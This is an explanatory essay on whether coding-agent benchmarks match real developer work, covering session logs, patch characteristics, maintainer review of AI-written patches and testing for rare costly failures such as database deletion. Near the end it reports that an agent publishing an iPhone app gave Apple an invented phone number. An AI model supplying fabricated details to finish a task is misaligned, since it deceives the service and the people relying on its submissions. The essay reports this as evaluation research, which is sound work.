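In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded how 43 developers, themselves included, used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The collection covers about 4,300 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026, with 357,161 language model calls and 432,510 tool calls. The public version omits the text of messages and tool results to protect privacy, so it shows how much the agents did but not what users asked for.

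A SWE-bench task resembles one request in such a session. The median session had one request, but a few extremely long sessions raised the average to 9.2, and the top 1% had at least 137. In long sessions, the agent's context fills with earlier files, instructions and tool results, and a later request may depend on any of them. An agent that starts each benchmark task afresh has no such earlier material to handle.

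The benchmark's single-request format therefore looks typical if an evaluator samples sessions at random, but not if they sample requests. At least half of TraceLab's sessions had no more than one request, but the shorter half of the sessions contained only about 5% of all requests. Nearly all randomly sampled requests will come from longer sessions, so a test built from them should also supply the earlier conversation.

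### Comparing the code changes

Two tasks labelled "bug fix" can require very different work. In September 2026, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measured the reference patches for 2,487 tasks in five benchmarks. Their approach resembles the workload characterization that processor researchers use, but the features describe changes to code:

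- **Spread** is how widely a patch is distributed across files and folders.
- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by all added and removed lines. A patch that adds 30 lines and removes 10 scores 0.75.
- **Centrality** covers how much the changed code is connected to the rest of the project, how often programmers have recently changed it, and how complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three measures. Some differences came from how the developers made the tasks. FeatureBench's developers deleted working code and asked agents to restore it, so its reference patches consist almost entirely of additions. FeatBench's developers chose only changes that modified existing functions without adding or deleting any. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of feature development, but a company that mainly modifies old code would learn more from FeatBench.

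Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six agents on all the tasks, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six agents, successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and affected less central code, though the associations were modest. A benchmark with mostly small, isolated changes could therefore overstate how well agents would do at a company whose work often affects shared components.

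A company can calculate the same measures for its own past changes and look for kinds of changes that the benchmark lacks. Even if the results match closely, these measures miss much of what makes programming difficult, such as unclear requirements or the need to know the business. For example, restoring a deleted function can produce the same patch as inventing a new one, even though the work is different.

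### Would the project accept the patch?

A benchmark can use realistic tasks but grade them unrealistically. SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes the tests, while in an open-source project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing the two. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

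Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. For example, an approval rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with about 35 points before it.

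Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Stronger tests, such as those SWE-ABS added, could catch some of these. Other patches worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Tests of a program's behaviour can't detect those faults.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

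### What usage logs leave out

Usage logs are the best available evidence of what people ask coding agents to do, but they come from unusual groups of users. The developers recorded in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to install a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. TraceLab's records come from people connected to its research team. Neither collection can show how, for example, a bank's programmers use an agent on private code.

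SWE-chat can also miss failed work because it only receives logs attached to saved code. If a user gives up and discards everything, the session may never appear. The sessions that do appear have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing and had completely failed, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

Users' requests also depend on what they trust agents to do. A developer who believes an agent can't safely change the payment system won't ask it to, so a benchmark built from that developer's logs will contain no payment tasks. A company planning to give agents more responsibility needs to test them on this missing work. The problem is larger outside programming, where agents may have few users whose logs could supply tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks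 from 43 benchmarks onto US occupations and finds that agent development centres on programming, while most jobs and pay are elsewhere.

Researchers then discard most of what they collect. RealSWE started with 5,851 sessions. Keeping only first requests for new code or debugging left 1,589, more than half of which contained text written by an agent or inserted by a tool. Removing these and a few unusable requests left 718, or 12% of the original number. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reduced 20,000 sessions to 129 tasks. The selection kept the mix of task types similar to real use, but also favored tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. This makes the test more informative, but its average score no longer estimates how often an agent succeeds on ordinary requests.

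Use also changes quickly. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Some of these changes may reflect new kinds of users rather than new habits. Shi and colleagues propose sampling new sessions regularly, which keeps a benchmark up to date but makes scores from different years hard to compare. An evaluator could keep a fixed set of older tasks alongside the new ones to measure progress.

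### Testing for rare and costly failures

Slinko and colleagues point out that matching a benchmark to the frequency of real requests will remove rare ones, including some that matter a great deal. They recommend testing these separately, and their examples include commands that destroy data and reviews of code that affects security.

Suppose one request in 1,000 gives the online shop's coding agent a chance to delete its order database. A random sample of 500 requests has only a 39% chance of including even one such case. If the agent makes the mistake in 5% of these cases and each deletion costs €100,000, the expected cost is

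0.001 × 0.05 × €100,000 = €5 per request

Ordinary mistakes might occur in 20% of requests and cost €10 each to correct, or about €2 per request. The rare mistake then costs more overall, even though it barely affects the agent's average score. The shop could write 200 different tasks in which deletion is possible and report the failure rate on them separately.

Evaluators may also want to test work that few people yet give to agents. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for running a few long tasks in real settings and studying the logs closely. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The log also showed that the agent had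 given Apple an invented phone number. A single run can't show how often an agent would succeed, but this one showed that App Store operators should prepare for agents submitting apps in large numbers.
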